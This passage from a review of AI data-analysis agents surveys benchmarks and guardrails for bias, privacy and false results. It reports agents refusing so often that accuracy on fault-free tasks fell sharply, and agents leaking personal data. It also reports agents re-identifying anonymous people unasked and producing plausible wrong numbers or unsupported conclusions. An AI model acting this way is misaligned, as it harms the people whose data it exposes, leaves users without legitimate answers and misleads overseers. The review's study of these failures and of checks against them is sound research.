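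Asking for supporting results has a clearer effect. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs instead of two, although its estimates barely changed. It was following the user's instruction, so this is not a hidden bias in the model. The danger is that someone who reads only the conclusion will not know about the instruction. Bertran and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should publish their prompts along with their code and data.

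Another common safeguard is to write down in advance what would count as support, but this did not help much when the agent wrote the rule itself. Eight of the 20 Claude Code runs with the confirmatory prompt had such a rule, and at least six of them still declared support. A rule written by someone with no stake in the result might work better.

In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 53% to 57% of runs by agents told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the other runs. Auditing narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

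### Running many defensible analyses

Agents can run many analyses cheaply, which makes it easy to search for a convenient result but also possible to check how unusual a result is. Miao and colleagues had agents with different beliefs analyse the immigration data, logged every attempt and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. This reference set cost about $100, and 71% of its analyses gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the sampling of people did.

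They then calculated an "m-value" for each result reported by human teams. This is twice the share of the agents' analyses with results at least as low, or at least as high, whichever share is smaller. One human analysis with a strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses had results at least as low. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if teams had drawn them at random from the agents' analyses.

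A low m-value is a reason to look more closely at a result, but it does not prove the result wrong, because an expert might choose an unusual method that is better. The 71% figure does not mean a 71% chance of a negative effect, because agents may repeat the same poor choice. The set also depends on which agents produce it, although a second set from Codex agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold.

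Repeated analysis also cannot correct bias in the data. If linkage missed 20% of one group's events, every analysis of the linked table would lack those events.

### Who should choose the sources

Seedat and colleagues suggest having people guide an agent's initial assumptions and data sources as a possible way to keep it from reinforcing a skewed starting point, but they have not tested this. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) found that over 90% of 45 data science agents lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

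Human input could catch some obvious omissions. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an AI system in Iceland with open web search. In 287 answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Of the citations that the researchers could match to a media survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. An Icelandic editor drawing up a list of sources would probably have included RÚV.

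But the editor would bring other preferences, and the agent could still choose unevenly from the list. In the hospital example, an analyst who reads only English might list the same English-language dashboards the agent would have found. Choosing the sources by hand therefore moves much of the bias from the agent to the person. This can be an improvement, because other people can read a written list, question it and add to it, whereas the agent's choices may leave no record.

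It would probably be better for people to define the population first, for example all cities above a certain size, and to set how many to include from each region and language. The agent could then search for sources and report which places it did not cover. A fair trial would compare this approach with a list of sources chosen by people and an unrestricted search, checking all three against a complete, independently compiled register of cities.

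## Tests of privacy and of use beyond the permitted purpose

An agent can choose its sources fairly and report every value correctly but still use data in a way that nobody authorised. Three common tests for unauthorised use can give different results for the same case.

The simplest test is access permission, which a use passes if the agent's account may open the data. Purpose limitation depends on why the organisation collected the data. Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, depends on the norms of the setting. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) explains that a flow of information can break those norms because of who sends the information, who receives it, what kind it is or the terms on which it moves. For example, someone's personal shopping list doesn't belong in a message to a colleague about office supplies, even though it contains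 no secrets.

Suppose the hospital's fundraising office asks an agent for 200 people who might donate to a new cancer ward. The agent can open the patient files with its login, so it picks former cancer patients who live in wealthy areas. The access check passes, even though the patients disclosed their symptoms to a doctor, not a fundraiser, and the hospital collected the diagnoses to treat them.

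| Use | Access permission | Purpose limitation | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing donors by diagnosis | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Reading an allergy record in an emergency, with a login that does not cover it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Confirming a clinic visit by email to an address the whole family reads | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
| Averaging waiting times from referral files | Passes | Depends on safeguards | Arguable |

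The last row is the hospital agent's original task, which is harder to judge than it may look. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats statistical use as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if suitable safeguards protect the people concerned. It would be much easier to justify an agent that read only two dates per patient than one that read whole referral letters.

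### Where data can escape

Lahjouji and Colaco argue that checking the answer before the user sees it, as a company can do with a simple chatbot, is not enough for a data agent. The agent handles sensitive data in many places before it answers. In the fundraising example, a filter on the finished list of donors would miss the sensitive data in these earlier steps. The query itself shows that someone is looking for cancer patients, and the rows it returns contain names and diagnoses. The agent might send home addresses to an outside mapping service in a tool call, or pass full records to a helper agent. It might also save notes to its memory, where they could resurface when a different employee uses the agent.

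Lahjouji and Colaco divide disclosures into six kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | The answer contains data the reader may not see | The agent tells a receptionist a patient's diagnosis |
| Intermediate step | Data escapes through a query, a result or a tool call | A mapping service receives patients' addresses |
| Schema and metadata | The structure of the data gives something away | A column name shows that the hospital records HIV status |
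| Inference and aggregation | Someone deduces a fact the agent never stated | An answer makes clear that a certain person's letter is in the files |
| Compositional | Several permitted answers reveal a fact together | Two payroll totals reveal one salary |
| Policy and consent | Correct data reaches the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose | Diagnoses reach the fundraising office |

One event can belong to several kinds, because policy and consent violations are classified by which rule the agent broke, while most other kinds are classified by how the data got out.

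### Two permitted totals

Compositional leakage is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose a company lets managers see payroll totals for a team but not individual salaries. An agent reports that a team of ten costs 612,000 a year, and later that the team without its newest member costs 549,000. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract them and learn that the newest member earns 63,000.

A rule against totals for fewer than five people would allow both answers. Ordinary reports from before and after the hire would also reveal the salary if no other pay changed, so nobody has to ask a suspicious question. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 would help somewhat. The totals would become 610,000 and 550,000, and the reader could conclude only that the salary is between 50,000 and 70,000. To prevent the leak altogether, the agent would have to compare each new total with every earlier one the reader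 might have seen, including totals it gave to other people.

Lahjouji and Colaco consider compositional leakage one of the two least protected risks. They don't clearly separate it from aggregation. They count combined statistics from a single database as aggregation, but they also call any disclosure that needs two or more answers compositional, so the payroll totals fit both descriptions.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether agents can prevent someone from inferring private information by combining the answers of several agents. In one example, separate agents hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. In 119 invented scenarios, agents that reasoned step by step blocked only 31% of sensitive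 queries with one model and 39% with another.

Agents that considered what the questioner might be trying to learn blocked 89–97% of sensitive queries, but the success rate for harmless combinations fell from 65–76% to 53–62%. When the agents shared their histories and each had a veto, they blocked 86–90% of sensitive queries, and harmless combinations succeeded 66–70% of the time. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan in every scenario, so the results are closer to a worst case than to typical use.

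### Using only what the task needs

Data minimisation is the principle of using personal information only where the task requires it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents follow this principle, using 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. In one task, an agent had to approve a code change after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. It approved the change but also mentioned the absence in its comment.

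The agents leaked irrelevant personal information in 46% of tasks with GPT-4o mini, 36% with GPT-4o, 25% with GPT-4 Turbo, about 12% with two Llama models and 10% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old. None of the agents completed half of the tasks, and an agent that gives up early has less chance to leak, so the rates may make the weaker agents look safer than they are. Most of the leaks came in long texts such as forum posts. A prompt that explained the principle and gave worked examples cut the rates to between 6% and 18%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

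Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each item would be acceptable. They concluded that such questions make models look more careful than they are, but their figures support this only in part. The published comparison appears to list task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores in their place, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini looked much more careful when questioned than when acting, GPT-4 Turbo hardly differed, and the two Llama models looked less careful. Testing agents in action is still the better method because it measures the behaviour that matters.

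*GapLeak* (2026) points out that instructions of this kind restrict which data an agent may use, but the agent can still access the rest.

### Sharing with the right people

More recent benchmarks test contextual integrity. Goel and Gurevych built 117 scenarios around everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update, and gave 15 agents the contents of a user's calendar, messages and other applications. Twelve of the agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 longer tasks across 11 applications. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check in its message to the hiring manager.

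| Benchmark | Agent | Completed the task | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Gurevych | Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Goel and Gurevych | GPT-5.4 mini | 52.1% | 60.7% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's agent kit | 96.9% | 45.0% |
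| Guo and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit | 99.0% | 94.4% |

These rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary work. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other agents had leaked, and advise readers to use the results only to rank agents. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. That choice may also distort the ranking, because tasks on which one OpenAI model leaked could be especially hard for another.

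The agents that completed nearly all their tasks included some of the most careful and the least careful, so skill at the task is a poor guide to discretion. The software around the model also mattered, as the two GPT-6 Astra results show.

On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. What they shared seems to depend more on how secret an item looks than on whether it is appropriate for the recipient, which is the central question in contextual integrity.

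Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks when each task was run once, and on 46.0% at least once when each was run five times. If every task had carried the same independent risk of a leak on every run, the second figure would have been about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks.

An agent that refuses many scenarios can have a low leak rate even if it often leaks in the others. One agent in the study by Goel and Gurevych leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in about a third of the rest.

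Test designers also have to decide what counts as inappropriate. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three people with different attitudes to privacy, kept only the items that all three wanted withheld, and had a model check them against the text of privacy laws. They did not show these rules to the agents. Requiring all three to agree removes many doubtful cases, but their opinions are not independent because one model played all three roles.

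Workplace hierarchy may also affect how much models disclose. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on office tasks and found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. The models disclosed significantly more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates.

### Roles in database queries

If an agent logs in to a database as the user, the database can enforce the user's permissions itself. If it uses a broader account, the model has to work out what each user may see. Two benchmarks, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) and *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), test this ability by giving the model a question, a description of the database and the user's permissions. The model must then either write a query or refuse. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude from earlier benchmarks that even strong models handle such permissions poorly, especially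 conflicting ones.

These benchmarks test only whether the user is allowed to access the data. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* checks whether a query stays within the tables, columns and operations that the user's role allows. The search for donors would pass if the user's role included the diagnosis column.

### Leaks between cooperating agents

Agents that share a task can expose data to one another without that data ever reaching the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent and then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

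The study tested five models, all now old, on 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and business. Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2% to 27.2%. But 68.8% of runs leaked in messages between agents, and 46.7% leaked in shared memory. In 68.9% of runs, there was a leak in at least one of the three places, so checking only the final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak.

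El Yagoubi and colleagues use a strict definition of a leak, which includes any sensitive field that one agent passes to another unnecessarily, even if no outsider sees it. They argue that systems log and store such messages, so more people may be able to read them later. That makes the messages a risk, though a smaller one than sending the same record to a stranger.

### The missing benchmark

In June 2026, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data stores under one privacy policy. Each benchmark they reviewed focuses on one store, such as a database, a document collection or the agent's memory. An agent could therefore pass separate tests of its queries and its memory and still read a salary from a database, save it and forward it to another agent a week later.

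Newer benchmarks have narrowed this gap. Guo and colleagues' benchmark combines applications in 39 ways, but each task has its own list of protected items and the scoring covers only what reaches outside recipients. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) has 144 cases with teams of four agents. Some of the cases test whether several items together reveal a protected fact. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) arranges 5,873 tasks into 986 sequences and includes agents' memory. None of these benchmarks seems to cover databases, documents, tools, memory and messages between agents together under one organisation's policy.

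### Putting names to anonymous records

Organisations often remove names from data before they reuse it. This protects people only if nobody can link the records back to them, and until recently this linking took a skilled person hours. Several 2026 studies tested whether agents can do it.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took profiles that users of the forum Hacker News had publicly linked to their real names, removed the identifying details, and asked an agent to find each person. They also tested interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had already tested 24 of these interviews and matched six to particular scientific works.

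In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) simulated phone-location records around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) re-examined search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006.

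| Study | Records | Correctly identified | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum profiles | 226 (67%) | 25 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 (27%) | 2 |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 location records | 18 (42%) | 1 |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | Up to 48% | Varied by model |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 search histories, chosen for their detail | 10 (25%) | Not given |

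The location records cost an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. Forum profiles cost $1 to $4 each.

Most of these tests probably overstate the risk to a typical person. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link a forum account to their real name are easier to find than those who try to stay anonymous. Errors would also matter more in a wider population. The agent gave a wrong name for 7.4% of the forum accounts tested, all of which belonged to people with a public profile to find. If only 100 of 1,000 anonymous authors had a public profile, and the agent named the wrong person at the same rate across all 1,000, it would identify 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly. Each error could link a stranger to someone else's private history.

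The most important finding for data agents is that they sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two invented datasets with overlapping details and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right named person in 16 of 20 cases. The sample was small and every record had a match, but the result shows that an agent can identify people as a side effect of combining sources.

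Removing more names does not reliably prevent identification. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that models could identify and masked names and other specific terms, but at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Privacy instructions worked better, reducing identification accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search, so anyone who could read the agent's log could see it too.

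### What data-protection law requires

These results bear on when the GDPR applies. The law covers information about anyone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, so data can stop being anonymous as identification gets easier. Thees and colleagues argue that cheap agents strengthen the case for treating location records as personal data. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), a notice from Iceland's Data Protection Authority, describes new European guidelines on the question. Under them, data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. Britain makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it, subject to some defences.

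An organisation that uses an agent on personal data needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may use only the data that the purpose requires. To reuse the data for a new purpose, it generally has to consider how the two purposes relate, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences could be and which safeguards apply. Choosing donors by diagnosis would do badly on nearly all of these criteria. The rules also cover public information, and an organisation that collects personal data from websites normally has to inform the people concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

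Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, stated in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. The ICO warns against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that they would cover any task, and against connecting agents to databases they do not need. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance.

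In February 2026, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, issued guidance titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. According to Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the guidance requires the responsible organisation to design and document its data flows. It also calls for a specific analysis of who is responsible when an agent uses outside services.

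The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board that coordinates Europe's data-protection regulators, covers scraping to train AI models. It does not directly address an agent that visits 50 websites to fill in a table, though the GDPR still applies to any personal data the agent collects. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the draft all but rules out consent as a legal basis and that the board expects most developers to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing their aims against people's rights. Another firm, Reed Smith, adds that collecting sensitive data by accident is not automatically unlawful if the developer has concrete safeguards, such as filtering.

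### Website terms and crawler rules

Many website owners publish a robots.txt file, which sets rules for which parts of a site automated crawlers may visit. Under RFC 9309, the 2022 internet standard for these files, the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a crawler can technically ignore them. They can still have legal effect. EU copyright law generally permits copying for text and data mining, but owners can opt out in machine-readable form, and many use robots.txt to do so. It is less settled whether the file covers an agent that opens one page at a user's request.

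Terms of use are contracts, and whether they bind a visitor depends on the country and on whether the visitor accepted them. In an American dispute over public LinkedIn profiles, an appeals court held in 2022 that scraping them probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that the scraper, hiQ Labs, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

Collecting data can raise privacy concerns even when the website permits it. For example, if a hospital's site allows crawlers and lists waiting times under each specialist's name, an agent that copies the list is still collecting personal data.

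## Trials of guardrails against false data

The simplest guardrail in the earlier experiments had the model write a line stating whether retrieval succeeded. This greatly reduced misreporting, but it works only if the model reads the tool's reply correctly and follows the instruction. Most other guardrails move part of the decision to software or a person.

Zhang's eight checkpoints are a useful map of where such guardrails can act. The table applies them to the waiting-times task.

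| Checkpoint | What it does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Keeps the history, versions and sources of the data | Stores the page and date behind each wait | Storage |
| Interface | Limits the operations and names the agent can use | Accepts only hospitals listed in a register | Some questions become impossible to ask |
| Admission | Checks the whole plan before it runs | Rejects a plan that averages weeks with days | Rejects some good plans |
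| Execution | Runs each operation predictably and logs it | Retries a failed request without counting it twice | Delay |
| Evidence | Attaches the conditions of each result | Adds "20 of 60 departments" | Can cost as much as the query |
| Claim gate | Compares each claim with its result | Blocks the 41 days for Eastmere | Fewer answers |
| Lifecycle | Flags saved results when their inputs change | Flags the table after a city corrects its figure | Needless updates |
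| Governance | Passes unresolved questions to a person | Asks what "waiting time" means | Users' time |

The checkpoints from the interface to the claim gate limit the damage from a bad plan, but they don't make the model more likely to choose a good one. Other researchers have tested several of these checkpoints separately.

### Validated tools instead of new code

Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, tested a strict version of the interface checkpoint. They asked language models to analyse rivers and rainfall in the output of a climate simulation. In one condition, the model wrote its own Python script. In the other, it could only choose from 24 validated tools and specify how to connect them, and software then checked this plan against the tool catalogue and ran it.

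The seven tasks ranged from a three-step summary of river gauges to a 23-step study of the water cycle in six river basins. Six language models attempted each task four times, for 168 runs per condition. A run succeeded only if its final numbers matched a reference exactly and it produced all the expected plots. When a run crashed, the model received the error message and could try again up to three times.

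| Outcome | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repairs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 (82%) | 143 (85%) | 9 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| Plausible but wrong | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Repairing the models' own code often replaced crashes with plausible wrong numbers, as happened in 39 of the 61 scripts that stopped crashing. A model can use an error message to fix a wrong file path, but it gets no message when it forgets to weight an average by area. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 26 of those 39 scripts, although they did best with the tools, succeeding in 83 of 84 first attempts.

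The gap between 5% and 82% probably overstates the benefit. The reference results seem to come from the same tools, so a script that used another defensible method or rounded differently would count as wrong. Some of the "plausible but wrong" results were within 1–2% of the reference. The models also couldn't look at the data before writing their scripts, as a modern coding agent can. But strict grading doesn't explain why 111 scripts crashed, compared with 23 tool plans.

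A validated tool can still give a wrong result if the model passes it the wrong inputs. All eight silent failures with the tools came from one small model, o4-mini. In one task, it read "1985–1989" as two separate years, so the tool worked correctly but analysed the wrong period.

The main drawback is limited flexibility. The 24 tools contain about 5,000 lines of code and cover only land and river analysis. Zhou and colleagues note that some models will still try to answer requests outside that scope with the tools they have. The tools also need maintenance, because a change in the simulation's variable names or file formats could make them return wrong results without raising an error.

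*Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a less restrictive design in which the agent can write its own SQL but must declare which tables each query uses. The software checks the query against what it has already found in those tables, and records the inputs and results. This allows more kinds of question than a fixed set of tools, but presumably also more queries that run without errors but answer the wrong question.

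### Better descriptions of data and measures

Even a good tool can mislead an agent if the tool's description is vague. During development, Zhou and colleagues' catalogue listed several evaporation datasets without naming the variable in each file, and every model they tested guessed the wrong variable. Listing one dataset per quantity, with its variable name, fixed the problem for every model.

Kuznetsov and colleagues want data providers to supply this kind of information with the data. They call their five requirements AWARE and include a sample contract for simulated sea-surface temperatures, written as a short machine-readable file.

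| Requirement | Meaning | In the sample contract |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Software can obtain the data and accept the licence without a person clicking through a website | The licence permits automatic retrieval |
| Well-described | Units, grids and known defects are machine-readable | Exclude or correct 1850–1870, when the simulation was still settling |
| Auditable | Each version has a fixed identity and a recorded history | A version number and a checksum, which reveals any change to the file |
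| Recipe-equipped | The data come with instructions that software can run | Weight averages by cell area, using a named companion file |
| Epistemically labelled | The label states what kind of data these are and which comparisons are valid | A free-running simulation, so do not compare it with observations year by year |

Describing the data to an agent may not be enough to change what it does. In the hydrology experiment, the models that wrote their own code received the same information about the data as the models with tools. In one script, GPT-5 found the variable for cell area but did not adjust for cells that were partly ocean. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore combine the contract with software that checks the agent's code for problems such as an unweighted average before it runs, and tests the results as they appear.

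AWARE's developers have not tested it in a controlled trial, but they suggest one that would keep the agent, model and tools the same and change only the description of the data. Writing the descriptions would take a lot of skilled work. The developers of one archive rewrote 1,768 terse entries to make it searchable in ordinary language. Coverage would also fall at first, because an agent restricted to well-described data would have to skip many useful datasets.

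Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three language models 100 questions about a retailer's database and scored the answers to 99 of them. Each model answered the questions twice, once with only the structure of the database and once with an added document of about 9,000 characters. In that document, an analyst who knew the data explained how to calculate each measure, which table to use for which question and how to read ambiguous terms.

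With the document, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4. One table recorded each shop's stock every day. Without the document, models often added up the daily figures and reported about 1,000 times the true stock. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today's date, although the data ended in 2009.

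The document added 14% to 22% to the text each model read and changed the average response time by less than two seconds. Each model answered between four and eight questions correctly without the document but incorrectly with it.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells software for defining measures, and one of the tested models graded the answers. The grader was not told which answers were produced using the document, which left little room for bias towards them. A bigger concern is that many questions were written to depend on quirks of the data that the document explained, so the gain could be smaller for a database with fewer quirks.

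Almost a third of the answers were still wrong, and nothing forced the models to follow the document. A company can instead build its definitions into software that rejects any query for an undefined measure. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which such software, when it failed, usually returned no answer, while models that wrote their own queries gave confident but wrong numbers. Rejecting queries leaves some questions unanswered, but users can see when that happens.

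### Counts that have to add up

A data service's description doesn't help when the service malfunctions. Dip and colleagues built a guardrail called SilentGuard that tests a service by sending it related queries. Suppose an agent requests the number of urgent heart patients, and the service returns 120. SilentGuard then requests the number of non-urgent heart patients and the total number of heart patients. The urgent and non-urgent counts should add up to the total. If the service ignores the urgency condition, it returns 120 for all three queries, and the counts don't add up.

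SilentGuard repeats a failed check once. If the numbers are still inconsistent, it hides the count from the agent and accepts only a count that has passed the check. SilentGuard cut the share of wrong answers in faulty runs from 74.0% to 1.7% for seven open-weight models, and from 70.2% to 0.5% for three newer OpenAI models. With the open-weight models, a checklist in the prompt, a reviewer model and non-binding warnings each left about 72% to 74% of answers wrong.

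When the newer models had to run the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused too often.

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with "cannot be determined". If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, the open-weight models answer 67% of all tasks with SilentGuard, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without it, they answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, that means about 650 right answers and 22 wrong ones with the guardrail, and about 680 right and 221 wrong without it. Losing about 30 right answers to avoid about 200 wrong ones seems worthwhile for most uses.

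The check can't detect errors that keep the sums consistent, such as a search that treats words with the same stem as identical. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. Missing values can also cause false alarms. A patient with no recorded urgency would appear in the total but in neither group, so SilentGuard could withhold a correct count.

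Dip and colleagues also tried a version that recalculated the count in a different way instead of withholding it. This version gave more answers, but in 216 tests with the new faults, it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified. A user would probably trust these counts more than an ordinary answer.

A simpler check, software that rejects any name missing from a service's official list, worked just as well in one common situation. Of 15 public research services, 11 mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request without returning an error. When the researchers gave agents documentation for nine services with one condition slightly misnamed, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. The check reduced wrong answers to 21.0%, and it raised right answers from 3.5% to 70.8% because an agent that sees an error can correct its request.

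### Tying claims to sources

Software can check a name or reference by looking it up. A climate-analysis system built by Kuznetsov and colleagues checks each dataset name against the archive's current list before searching. It also checks each DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, against the sources the agent retrieved. This is stricter than confirming that the DOI exists, because a model can cite a real paper from memory without opening it.

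These checks have caught fabricated references in practice, but Kuznetsov and colleagues don report no trial results on how many they miss or how often they reject a good reference. The lookups should be quick, but the agent can't cite a relevant paper it knows unless it has retrieved it. A match also doesn't show that the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

Numbers can be linked more tightly to the data. In a method that Zhang describes, the agent leaves a gap in place of every number in its report and points the gap to a particular result. Software checks the claim and then fills the gap. The gap for Eastmere would point to an empty field, so the figure of 41 days could not appear. The method would not detect a gap that pointed to the wrong field, such as the time waited by people still on the list. It also limits what the agent can certify, so a sentence blaming long waits on staff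 shortages would appear as uncertified text.

### Deciding when to abstain

An agent that may decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Conformal calibration sets the rule using questions with known answers. Suppose a hospital wants at most 10% of questions to receive a wrong answer. It first needs a confidence score for each answer. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had a model write 50 database queries per question. The score was the share of usable queries that returned the most common result. If all 50 queries are usable and 45 return the same result, the score is 0.9.

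The hospital then tests the agent on 1,000 questions whose answers it knows. It sets the cutoff at the lowest score that lets through at most 99 wrong answers. (The limit is 99 instead of 100 to allow for the limited sample.) From then on, the agent abstains whenever its score is below the cutoff. If new questions resemble the original 1,000, the expected share that receive a wrong answer is at most 10%.

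This depends on the hospital knowing which of the 1,000 answers were right. Liu and colleagues examined the usual shortcut of comparing each query's result with a reference query's on a single database. They set a limit of 10% on the share of questions answered wrongly in a test of 508 questions. Two SQL experts, who did not know the automatic verdicts, judged that one model had answered 20.0% of the questions wrongly and another 17.2%.

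A stricter automatic test, which compared the queries on several databases, was also unreliable. The experts judged 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but no more than half of those it rejected. Many disagreements seem to come from vague questions or faulty reference queries. An organisation that wants a meaningful 10% limit would therefore need experts to label a sample of its own questions, and new ones when its data or users change.

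The loss of coverage depends on the agent's initial error rate. In the retail test, models with written definitions still got about 320 of every 1,000 questions wrong. To bring errors down to 10% of the answers it releases, such an agent would have to withhold at least 245 answers, leaving 75 wrong ones among 755. That assumes a perfect score, which would flag only wrong answers. A real score would flag some right ones too, so the agent would have to withhold more.

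### Checking with another model

Many developers ask a second model to check the first one's claims. How much this helps depends on how many false claims the checker catches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 80 are false, and every checker wrongly blocks 5% of the true claims.

| Checker | False claims blocked | True claims blocked | Claims released | False among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
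| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Catches 90% | 72 | 46 | 882 | 0.9% |
| Catches 40% | 32 | 46 | 922 | 5.2% |

The weaker checker blocks more true claims than false ones. Adding another like it would reduce the false share from 5.2% to 3.4% if the two made their mistakes independently. But if the second checker missed the same 48 false claims and wrongly blocked another 5% of the true ones, the false share would rise to 5.5%.

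Language models tend to share mistakes. In one of the hydrology tasks, five of the six models averaged daily river flows over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths the extremes away. A majority vote among the models would have confirmed the error. Zhang also cites evidence that model judges favour their own writing and accept wrong answers more often when they are elaborately written. In one test, such answers raised the share of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%.

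A model judge does much better when it has evidence that the first model lacked. Dip and colleagues tested the same judge with and without the extra counts from the data service. They also varied whether its verdict was advisory or could block an answer.

| Judge | Wrong answers when it advises | Wrong answers when it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra counts | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| With the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

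The judge needed both the evidence and the power to act on it. Even with both, it let through more wrong answers than SilentGuard's simple sum, which let through 1.7%, and it took 47 seconds per faulty run rather than 19. It also flagged 13.9% of runs that had no fault. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a similar result for scientific papers, in which a model reviewer detected planted problems with 55% accuracy from the paper alone and 82% when it also had the code and logs.

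Logs are less useful for working out where an error began. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 agent runs, 443 of which ended in a plausible wrong answer. They asked 13 models to find the first step that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use, such as a wrong setting or a missing call, were the hardest to locate, and five commercial models found 11.6% of them on average. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% in runs of up to five steps to 23.9% in runs of 11 or more.

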